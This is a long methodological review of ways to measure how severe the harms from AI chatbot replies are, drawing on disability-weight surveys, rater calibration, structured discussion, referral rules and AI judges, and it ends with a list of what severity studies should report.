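*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test on harmful AI outputs, and it used ranking. The researchers gave 984 prompts to three small language models. Seventeen pairs of graduate students ranked the three replies to each prompt from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful), and gave a 0 to any reply that wasn't harmful. Two of the researchers also ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts. The overlap between their rankings and the students' was 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical.

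Less and more experienced raters agreed moderately, but the study can't show whether ranking works better than rating, because nobody rated the same replies on an ordinary scale. The researchers also didn't ask the students to look for factual errors, because spotting them takes outside knowledge.

The study clearly shows that ranks don't measure how severe a harm is. If the replies to one prompt are ranked 1, 2 and 3, the 1 is the least harmful of three harmful replies. If another prompt's replies get 0, 0 and 1, the 1 is the most harmful of the three. Either 1 could be a rude joke or a workable plan for a robbery. The 0 helps a little because it is the one rating that means the same thing for every prompt.

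*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also used best-worst choice on text from AI models, but to measure flattery. Annotators made 718 comparisons, each time picking the most and least intense praise from four sentences. Researchers have tested best-worst choice against rating scales on sentiment and hate speech, but apparently not on the severity of harm from AI outputs.

### How the public weighs diseases

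Public health researchers faced the same problem on a much larger scale in the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm from diseases and injuries worldwide. The study gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (as bad as death). A weight of 0.05 means that 20 years with the condition count as the same loss as one year of life. Ten health experts set the 1996 weights, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, and critics objected to leaving the choice to so few people.

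Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, used members of the public instead of the panel. They surveyed 13,902 people in randomly chosen households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people through a website. Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different health problem, and said which person was healthier. Each household participant answered 15 such questions.

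Specialists helped write the descriptions in everyday language, so participants didn't need medical knowledge. The household survey covered 108 conditions that could be described in 35 words or fewer and could plausibly last a lifetime. The lifetime requirement stopped people from confusing how bad a condition is with how long it lasts. The website covered all 220 conditions.

The researchers put 379,492 answers into a probit model to get a score for each condition. To convert these scores into weights, they needed to know how some of the conditions compared with death, so they asked some of the website's users to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease. For example, if someone thinks that preventing 10,000 cases of a condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the implied weight is 0.1. The researchers collected these comparisons for 30 conditions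 and used them to convert the scores of all 220.

| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 |
| Loss of both arms, with treatment | 0.044 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, with treatment | 0.047 |
| Loss of one arm | 0.130 |
| Urinary incontinence | 0.142 |
| Blindness | 0.195 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.281 |
| Heroin or other opioid dependence | 0.641 |
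| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 |

People in very different places gave similar answers. Each survey's scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the scores from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These correlations are slightly inflated because the combined scores include the survey being compared. A better test is to compare the scores from Tanzania, where participants had the least education, with those from the website, where 93% of users had gone beyond secondary school. Their correlation was 0.89. As with causes of death, the correlation is high partly because the conditions vary so much.

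Later surveys used similar methods with even larger samples, which shows that lay people can do this task in large numbers. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) covered four European countries. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) reported answers from 37,318 people about 231 conditions.

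### What critics of the disability weights found

Some of the weights look wrong. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* says that many of them "make no medical sense". In the table above, losing both arms, with treatment, has a third of the weight of losing one arm, and a treated spinal cord injury has a third of the weight of incontinence.

Short descriptions probably caused some of these results. Salomon and colleagues suspect that complete hearing loss scored so low because the description left out consequences such as anxiety and depression. They also suspect that drug dependence scored high because its description named the cause, which they had avoided for other conditions, and some participants may have been expressing disapproval. Short descriptions may also have exaggerated the agreement between countries by leaving out details that people would have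 judged differently.

The estimated size of a harm can change greatly with the wording and the method. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) included "full health" and "being dead" among the conditions that people compared, so they needed no separate questions about life-saving programmes. Their weight for complete hearing loss was 0.669, about 20 times the Global Burden of Disease study's 2010 weight of 0.033 and about three times its 2013 weight of 0.215.

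The step that ties the scores to death seems to be the weakest. Salomon and colleagues asked the questions for that step only on the website, so their household surveys can't show whether people in Tanzania and the United States agree about how blindness compares with dying. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* found that people answered consistently when they repeated the paired comparisons. But it used the global study's link to death, because earlier web surveys had produced poor answers to the kind of question that link requires.

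The claim that people everywhere agree is also disputed. In *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018*, weights from two Indian states had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.104 with the global weights. The comparison covered about 14 conditions, so the second figure is imprecise, but it is hard to reconcile with a true correlation near 0.9. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, since such studies use many designs, which Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues (2022) set out to compare in *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies*. The global project said in *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* that surveys in nine countries had found no systematic variation, and that it would keep using one set of weights for global comparisons even if some were found.

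Nobody seems to have used this method to rate AI outputs, but a developer could adapt it by having raters compare descriptions of consequences, such as "300 people have severe diarrhoea for three days", instead of the AI's replies. The descriptions should leave out who caused the harm and why, since blame seems to have raised the weights for drug dependence. The developer could trust the order of the resulting weights more than their sizes.

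The weights can also convert different injuries into one unit. If a reply would give 1,000 people severe diarrhoea for three days, the loss is 1,000 × 3 × 0.281 = 843 days of health, or about 2.3 years. A death that shortens someone's life by 40 years is about 17 times as bad. This calculation is only as accurate as the weights, but its result rises in proportion to the number of victims, which people's overall impressions rarely do.

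### Saying what each point means

A developer who prefers labelled points can describe the consequences that each one covers. On the scale Ford and colleagues used, a 3 is noticeable harm that is "manageable with some effort or adjustment", and a 4 is significant harm with long-lasting consequences. These descriptions are more helpful than "moderately harmful" and "very harmful" alone. But they don't account for the number of victims, so it's not obvious how a rater should score a reply that would make a million people ill for a week.

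*MME-Safety* scores minor, reversible harm from 1 to 3 and irreversible harm that isn't lethal from 4 to 6. Someone who followed this scale literally would score one lost fingertip higher than a million cases of flu from which everyone recovers. A developer can avoid this by asking raters about reversibility and the number of victims separately.

Bentley's clinicians agreed closely, which is indirect evidence that detailed descriptions help, but they were professionals. No one seems to have given lay raters the same AI outputs with and without a description of the consequences.

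For large harms, each point on the scale can stand for a quantity. If levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 deaths, four points cover a millionfold range, and a developer can add a fifth for larger disasters. The scale still compresses differences within each level, since replies that would kill 150 and 900 people would both be closest to level 2, but this compression is limited and the developer knows how large it is.

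The analyst then has to be careful with averages. Suppose two raters judge the same reply, and one answers 2 and the other answers 4. Their mean level is 3, which stands for 10,000 deaths. But the mean of the quantities is

$$\frac{100 + 1{,}000{,}000}{2} = 500{,}050$$

or about 500,000 deaths, which is 50 times as many. Averaging the levels is the same as taking the geometric mean of the deaths, $\sqrt{100 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = 10{,}000$, and a geometric mean gives much less weight to the highest estimate.

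Which figure is better depends on why the raters disagree. If one has understood the reply and the other hasn't, and nobody knows which, there is an even chance of 100 deaths or 1,000,000. The expected number is then about 500,000, far more than the 10,000 implied by the mean level. If both are making rough guesses at the same number, and are as likely to be 100 times too high as 100 times too low, 10,000 is the more sensible estimate. Either way, reporting only the average hides the fact that the raters differed by a factor of 10,000.

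Some researchers avoid this problem by using levels only as ranks. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses annotators' ordered judgments of severity to rank types of AI harm, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats MIT's severity levels as ordered categories. This is the right choice when the levels have no quantities attached. But ranks can't show that, with the death tolls above, 10,000 replies at level 2 would do as much harm as one at level 4.

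Some expert surveys on AI risk define severity levels by number of deaths, but there seems to be no published comparison of such levels with an ordinary five-point scale for rating AI outputs.

### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Even with described points, one person's 3 may be another's 1. A developer can measure this by having everyone rate the same few reference cases, whose consequences are spelled out. For example:

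| Item | Farah's score | George's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case: one person is ill for a day | 1 | 0 |
| Reference case: one person loses a hand | 3 | 1 |
| Reference case: ten people die | 4 | 3 |
| New chatbot reply | 3 | 1 |

Farah and George gave the new reply very different scores, but each gave it the same score as the lost hand, so they may agree about its severity. The correction would have been less useful if Farah had given the reply a 4. Her scale went no higher, so she might have meant that the reply was as bad as ten deaths or as bad as a million.

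With more raters and items, a statistical model can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it. Researchers have done this with social media comments rated for hate speech. The simplest models assume that a strict rater adds roughly the same amount to every score, but Mishra and colleagues warn that the differences in how people use scales are often more complicated.

In one dataset, people rated the toxicity of 107,620 online comments from 0 to 4. Religious raters tended to give higher scores, and subtracting a constant from their scores could correct for that strictness. But a step up in their scores was also a weaker sign that the rest of the crowd would find a comment more severe, and the subtraction would not change that.

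A correction can also remove differences that a developer should keep. If the reference cases are demeaning images, people from the group that the images mock may give them higher severity scores because they understand the harm better. The model would treat these raters as strict and lower all their scores. Reference cases with countable consequences, such as injuries, are safer because reasonable people have less room to disagree about what happened.

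Most of the reference cases should probably go where raters disagree most. In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues found that people's average scores on a 0-to-100 scale rose with the level of harm they had built into the prompts (a correlation of 0.59), but that scores varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Several cases between a minor injury and a death might therefore be more useful than several insults. No published test seems to show whether reference cases make lay ratings of AI outputs more accurate, and reference cases can't help a rater who fails to notice the danger in a reply.

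### Asking about small probabilities

A percentage box is a poor way to ask about a chance of 1 in a million. A developer can ask for odds instead and show raters familiar events for comparison, as the tournament survey did. Some raters may find it easier to first choose a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", and then narrow it down.

The risk is that raters will simply copy the examples. To find out, a developer can give different lists to randomly chosen groups. Suppose one group sees examples down to 1 in 10,000 and another sees examples down to 1 in 10 million, and both rate the same reply:

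| Result | Median with the shorter list | Median with the longer list | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5 million | The answers follow the list |
| Second possibility | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 80,000 | The answers hardly depend on the list |

In the first case, the developer shouldn't use either number to calculate expected harm. The answers may still show which replies raters consider more likely to cause harm, because the order can stay the same even when the numbers change, as it did when the tournament survey changed its form. In the second case, the estimates are stable enough to be worth checking against real frequencies, although they could still be wrong.

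With four groups, a developer can also try percentages and odds, each with and without examples, and see which change has the larger effect.

The form can also show raters what their answers imply and let them revise. If someone gives each of 1,000 replies a 1% chance of leading to a mass poisoning, the form could show that this implies about ten mass poisonings. Most people would probably then lower their estimates. That would remove an obvious absurdity, but it might also teach raters that the developer wants low numbers, so the form should save the first answers too.

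Researchers have used odds and comparison events in questions about the chance of extinction, and have compared question formats on rare events whose frequency they can count. They apparently have not done either with AI outputs. A developer could first compare formats on safe laboratory tasks, then keep the format that brings lay estimates closest to the true frequency.

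## Informing raters, dividing the work and combining the ratings

A rater who doesn't know that salty broth may harm a newborn can't learn it from a rating form. The developer has to supply that fact or give the AI's reply to someone who already knows it. The developer then has to combine the ratings without losing the rating of the one person who saw the danger.

### Rules, facts and practice

The cheapest help is a written rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group got different instructions:

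| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't raise agreement, but the detailed guidelines raised it a lot. However, the experiment measured only agreement, and an arbitrary rule, such as labelling every post with an exclamation mark hateful, might have raised it even more. Röttger and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines for developers who want raters to apply one specified belief, and questions about personal opinion for those who want to learn what people think.

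Training on a safety policy can therefore teach raters to copy the policy, including its gaps. If the policy forbids only encouragement to drink, well-trained raters will all pass the dangerous advice that a heavy drinker should stop overnight.

A rule can also change people's answers without making them more consistent. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees. Twenty-five of the people saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet. This group wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the group without the rule, but agreement was very low in both groups (alphas from 0.18 to 0.29). Ross and colleagues conclude that people who saw the rule partly adopted its definition as their own opinion. But those people may just have been applying the rule, since it was Twitter's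 policy on what to ban.

A developer can find out what raters learned from training by testing them on replies where domain experts disagree with the policy. Raters who repeat the policy's mistakes have learned to apply its rules without learning to judge the harms themselves.

Giving people facts has had mixed results. Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018), in *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, gave lay people and experts detailed descriptions of 28 hazards from food and everyday items. The lay people's rankings were much like those of another lay group that got no descriptions, but differed significantly from the experts' on 18 hazards. According to a conference summary, *Food Risk Prioritization*, the 92 lay people were more worried about pesticides and genetically modified food, while the 14 experts were more worried about bacteria and allergens.

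Two other studies are more encouraging. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared a national survey about homeland security risks with a method in which people study and discuss summaries of the risks. The discussion method produced better-informed rankings with fewer signs of bias, although the participants probably differed as well as the methods. Rocks, Schubert and Soane (2017), in *Engaging with comparative risk appraisals*, gave 2,065 people summaries of 12 environmental risks. The participants' judgments differed from those of experts when they assessed each risk separately, but were similar when they ranked all 12 together.

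Comparison can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the food study also ranked their hazards together. Many of them probably had opinions about pesticides before they read anything, and trust was an important predictor of their rankings. Few crowd raters have an opinion about gallstones, so facts might change more ratings on that topic, but apparently nobody has tested this on AI outputs.

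Rankings of this kind also give only the order of the risks. *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks* describes adding a step because a ranking alone couldn't show whether the top risk was materially worse than the bottom one.

There is less evidence on practice. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), three people rated 50 sentences from reviews of scientific papers, discussed their disagreements and could then change their ratings. The highest kappa between any two of them was 0.74 before the discussion and 0.83 afterwards. The two who agreed best then rated 300 new sentences, with a kappa of 0.60 before they discussed them and 0.92 afterwards. Because the second figure covers sentences they had just discussed, the first is a better guide to how well they would agree on the next batch when rating alone. It provides no evidence that the earlier discussion had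 helped.

Raters should learn more about harm from feedback based on outcomes, which is the kind weather forecasters get. A developer could write practice replies that match old cases from a poisons unit, and tell raters what happened to the patient after they rate each one.

### Discussion without a vote

The IDEA protocol is a structured way for a group to estimate a number. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Applied to a chatbot's reply, it would go like this:

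1. Each rater privately estimates how many people the reply could harm, giving a low figure, a high figure, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates and reasons without names.
3. The group discusses what the question means and what the evidence is, with no need to agree.
4. Each rater privately makes a new estimate.
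5. An analyst averages the new estimates.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which they could later score. Seventy-six people answered, and 58 stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed any best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it.

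Some of the largest gains in accuracy came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant estimated the number of starfish in a two-minute survey at 60, then corrected it to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Raters who misread a severity scale could also become more accurate once the misunderstanding is cleared up.

The overall effect was modest, though. The typical participant changed only three best guesses, and when a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth just 52% of the time. The participants were also mostly researchers and other professionals, not lay people. No group revised its answers without discussion, so a second look alone might explain the improvement. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes another experiment that compared questions people had discussed with questions they hadn't, and reports that discussion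 improved their second answers.

Discussion makes raters less independent, but perhaps only slightly. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used the IDEA protocol to forecast geopolitical events. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also used geopolitical forecasts, found that the loss of independence was fairly small and that better group accuracy made up for it.

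Discussing a yes-or-no verdict is riskier. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) explains that people in the majority rarely change their vote, so the majority grows whether or not it is right. Sharing numbers first doesn't reliably prevent this, and the vote can get worse even as the estimates improve. Say a reply would make 120 people ill, and the developer counts anything over 100 as severe. Five raters first estimate 20, 40, 60, 110 and 130, an average of 72, and two of them call the reply severe. After talking, they settle on 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95. The average has risen to 91, closer to the true 120, but none of the raters now calls the reply severe.

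A developer should therefore save the private answers raters gave before the discussion, and treat any early warning as a reason for referral, even if the rater later withdraws it. Structured argument may still help with hard cases. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) note in *Cicero* that combining separate answers often fails on the hardest problems because most people are confused. In their system, crowd workers debated a case over several turns, and this improved accuracy on difficult tasks.

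### Who should judge what

A sensible division of work depends on what someone needs to know to see the harm:

| Output | Who rates it | When to refer it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm, such as a plain threat | Lay raters | If any rater sees severe harm, or the panel splits |
| Social harm, such as a demeaning stereotype | A varied lay panel that includes the people concerned | If their ratings differ from everyone else's |
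| Technical harm, such as a drug dose or computer code | Domain experts | If the experts disagree |
| Anything that might contribute to mass deaths | Several domain experts, working separately | Always, before any lay rater sees it |

When crowd raters disagree about a social harm, the item is a good candidate for specialist review. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a specialist relabelled 120 TikTok items that crowd workers had judged for hate speech. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and pay a specialist to review the rest. This would be a bad rule for drug doses, because a unanimous panel may include nobody who knows the drug.

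Raters from outside a group can be too lenient or too strict about content that concerns it. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than Asian raters did to content about Asians, but higher ratings than group members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A developer won't know which way a panel of outsiders errs until members of the group have rated a sample.

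It is also worth checking whether raters described as experts have relevant expertise. The "domain experts" in *MetaHarm* (2025), a collection of 19,422 YouTube videos, were ten trained students of communication and digital media, who skimmed any video longer than five minutes. They agreed with one another on 87% of labels for addictive content but only 59% for hate and harassment. Among Hemming and colleagues' participants, neither self-rated knowledge nor years of experience had any important correlation with accuracy. Most of those participants knew something about marine science, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless. But a developer would do better to test candidates on cases with known answers than to rely on their CVs.

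Crowds can also be less accurate than professionals at fact-checking. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* reports that combining crowd judgments by simple rules gave less than 63% accuracy, compared with a professional benchmark of 72.8%.

Replies have to be sorted by subject before anyone rates their severity. If lay raters decide which replies need an expert, they will miss the danger in a dull sentence that corrects a recipe for poison. An automated filter can sort requests by topic, and it should err towards sending too many to experts. Lay raters should be kept away from weapons replies for another reason too, which is that showing a workable recipe to five of them spreads it.

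### AI models as raters

An AI model can read every reply without fatigue and was trained on more toxicology text than most crowd raters have read. But the published comparisons mostly measure agreement, which doesn't show whether the model judges severity well.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had three models judge 64 chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis. Clinicians had helped to write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether replies broke particular rules in a written rubric. Bentley and colleagues tested four AI judges on their suicide-risk form. The agreement figures are kappas for the other two studies and alphas for Bentley's:

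| Study | AI judges with humans | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.80 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.77 |

The top and bottom rows overstate how well the AI judges do, because they compare each judge with a consensus. A consensus contains less random error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. If experts' scores correlate with one another at 0.50 and their errors are independent, another expert of the same quality would correlate with the average of three of them at about 0.61. An AI model that correlated with that average at 0.50 would seem to match an expert but would be worse. When Bentley and colleagues instead added GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater, the overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. On that form, the model was about as good as another clinician,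 not better.

The same caution applies to the AI Incident Tracker. MIT says the tracker's program matches expert consensus about as closely as two experts match each other, but the article with the details has not been published yet, and MIT advises treating patterns in the data as indicative. The program also rates reports of harm that has already happened, which is easier than judging what harm a chatbot's reply might lead to.

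Agreement is also a poor guide to how many severe cases a judge catches. Bentley's four judges found between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm". GPT-5.2 had the highest recall, despite lower agreement with the clinicians than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude had the highest agreement but the lowest recall, so a developer who picked a judge by its alpha would have picked the one that missed the largest share of the dangerous behaviour, about 23%. Newer models may well do better, but the developer would still need to measure their recall.

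Some studies claim to have validated severity scores when they have tested something simpler. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI model scored 100 counselling dialogues on a severity scale, while two experts judged only whether each was harmful. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.33 and 0.39. The paper concludes that the severity scale captures clinically meaningful distinctions, but the experts' yes-or-no judgments can't show whether a dialogue scored 5 is worse than one scored 3.

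Consistent scores don't show that a model judges well either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small models whose scores hardly varied between runs but correlated only weakly with a human panel's. It also notes that model judges tend to favour their own text, so a developer shouldn't let a model grade its own replies.

Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that a majority vote across varied models beat single models at labelling harmful election posts. But in Reese's study, a jury of three models did no better than the best one alone (0.74 and 0.75). Atil and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that models' mistakes differ enough. They used three AI judges, all from 2024, whose rankings of harmful replies matched one another much more closely (overlaps of 0.68 to 0.78) than they matched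 the two researchers' rankings (0.44 to 0.57). The students' rankings were closer to the researchers' (0.66), and the students called more replies harmful than the AI judges did.

A model can explain a reply to lay raters instead of rating it for them. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) tested an AI discussion partner that questioned people about their labels. People changed labels where they saw a need, and became more confident. Their accuracy rose on one task, identifying relations in text, but couldn't be checked on the other, spotting sarcasm, because it has no agreed answers. Nobody seems to have tried this with the severity of harms from AI outputs. A model could tell raters about gallstones, for example, but if its explanation is wrong, every rater who reads it may make the same mistake with more confidence. Raters should give a private answer before they see the explanation.

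### One warning among five raters

Most studies combine ratings by averaging them or taking a majority vote, which is a poor way to find rare dangers. If one rater gives a reply a 4 because she recognises a dangerous chemical in it, and four others give it a 0, the average is 0.8, so the reply would rank below a mild insult that everyone rates 1.

Consider 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are severe. Five raters read every output independently. Each has a 0.3 chance of noticing a severe output and a 0.02 chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. The chance that at least three of the five flag a severe output is

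$$\binom{5}{3}0.3^3\,0.7^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.3^4\,0.7 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.163$$

so a majority vote finds about 1.6 of the 10. The chance that at least one of them flags it is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.832$, so referral on any single flag finds about 8.3. The same sums with 0.02 give the false alarms among the 990 harmless outputs:

| Rule for sending an output to an expert | Severe outputs found | Harmless outputs sent |
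|---|---|---|
| At least three of five raters flag it | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| At least two flag it | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| At least one flags it | 8.3 | 95 |
| One rater works alone and flags it | 3.0 | 20 |

The majority vote finds fewer severe outputs than a single rater would, and it requires five times as many lay ratings. Voting improves on individual raters when each is more likely than not to be right, but when each misses 70% of the severe outputs, the majority usually outvotes those who notice one.

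Compared with requiring two flags, referring outputs on a single flag finds about 3.6 more severe outputs but sends experts about 91 more harmless ones, or roughly 25 for each extra severe output. The extra reading is easier to justify when an output might kill someone than when it might annoy them, so a developer could use different rules for different subjects. In either case, the experts read about 100 outputs rather than 1,000.

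### When everyone misses the same thing

The figure of 8.3 depends on the raters being independent. If Ana misses a severe output, Ben must still have a 0.3 chance of noticing it. That is plausible when raters miss things because they are tired or reading quickly, but much less so when they miss a wrong dose because hardly anyone outside a pharmacy knows the right one.

Each rater could notice 30% of severe outputs overall in several ways, and the results would be very different:

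| How easy the 10 severe outputs are to notice | Majority vote finds | Any single flag finds |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater has a 0.3 chance with all ten | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| A 0.5 chance with five and a 0.1 chance with the others | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Everyone notices three and nobody notices the other seven | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the bottom row, adding a hundred lay raters would find nothing new. The raters would also agree perfectly about every severe output, so their reliability would look excellent. People do share mistakes like this. For example, the students and League members both thought accidents killed more people than stroke.

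A developer can test for shared ignorance by mixing in outputs that experts have judged severe. If the raters are independent and each has a 0.3 chance of noticing the harm, about 8 out of 50 such outputs should get no flags. If 25 get none, the raters have a common blind spot, and the developer can check what those 25 have in common. Having experts read a random sample of the unflagged outputs is less efficient. In the five-rater example, about 897 outputs get no flag and fewer than two of them are severe, so a sample of 100 would usually contain no severe outputs.

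The best remedy is to use raters who know different things. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) offers preliminary evidence that combining judgments from varied workers may reduce political bias. For technical harms, a nurse and an electrician would add more to a panel than two more people with the same background as the rest. An AI judge could be especially useful for raising extra flags. Even if it is less accurate overall than the lay panel, it may recognise a wrong dose that all five raters missed.

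### Models that estimate strictness

The best-known use of a strictness model on harmful text is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, describe how 11,143 online workers rated 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions about each. The researchers combined the answers into one score, on a scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Their model, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, is

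$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log of the odds that rater $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, chooses label $k$ over the label just below it. On the right side, $\theta_n$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to get a high label on that question, $\alpha_j$ is how reluctant the rater is to give high labels, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up to label $k$.

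If a comment has a $\theta$ of 1, and $\delta$ and $\tau$ are 0, a strict rater with an $\alpha$ of −1 has log odds of 2, and so an 88% chance of choosing the higher of the two labels. A lenient rater with an $\alpha$ of 1 has log odds of 0, and so a 50% chance. The two will often give different answers, and the model allows for this because both answers fit the same $\theta$. But it requires each rater to be consistent.

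The model can separate strict raters from raters who happened to get nasty comments only if they rate some of the same comments. Each worker therefore rated 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. The resulting scores had a reliability of 0.94.

This is much better than a raw average when each output gets only a few ratings, but Kennedy and colleagues warn that reliable ratings can still be biased, because raters may share a bias. If every rater thinks a nerve agent recipe is a cleaning tip, its $\theta$ will be low and precise. The scores also don't measure the size of a harm, such as how many people would be hurt. A difference of 1 between two scores multiplies the odds of a higher label by about 2.7.

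The model also gives each rater a single level of strictness, so it poorly describes someone who is strict about racism and relaxed about religion. The researchers used measures of fit, among other checks, to remove workers whose labels seemed poor. In a severity study, that step could remove the most valuable rater. For example, a toxicologist who passes the lurid replies and gives a 4 to a few dull ones will fit the model badly. An expert should read what such a rater flagged before the rater is dropped.

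### What a severity study should report

Poor instructions are common. *Thomson* (2026), a report on an AI model, cites a review of human-evaluation guidelines in which 77% had at least one of eight recurring faults, such as ambiguous definitions or unclear rating scales. Readers can find such faults only if researchers publish the instructions. A study of lay severity ratings should report:

- the exact question, scale and guidelines, and whether raters had to apply a policy or give their own view
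- who the raters were, what facts or practice they received, and whom the researchers excluded and why
- the reference standard, and how well the people behind it agreed with one another
- how many outputs were severe by that standard, and how the researchers chose them
- recall of severe items and the false-alarm rate for each kind of harm, with confidence intervals
- separate results for agreement, order and size
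- the rule for combining ratings, along with the individual ratings from before any discussion
- for an AI judge, the model version and prompt, and its agreement with single experts as well as with their consensus
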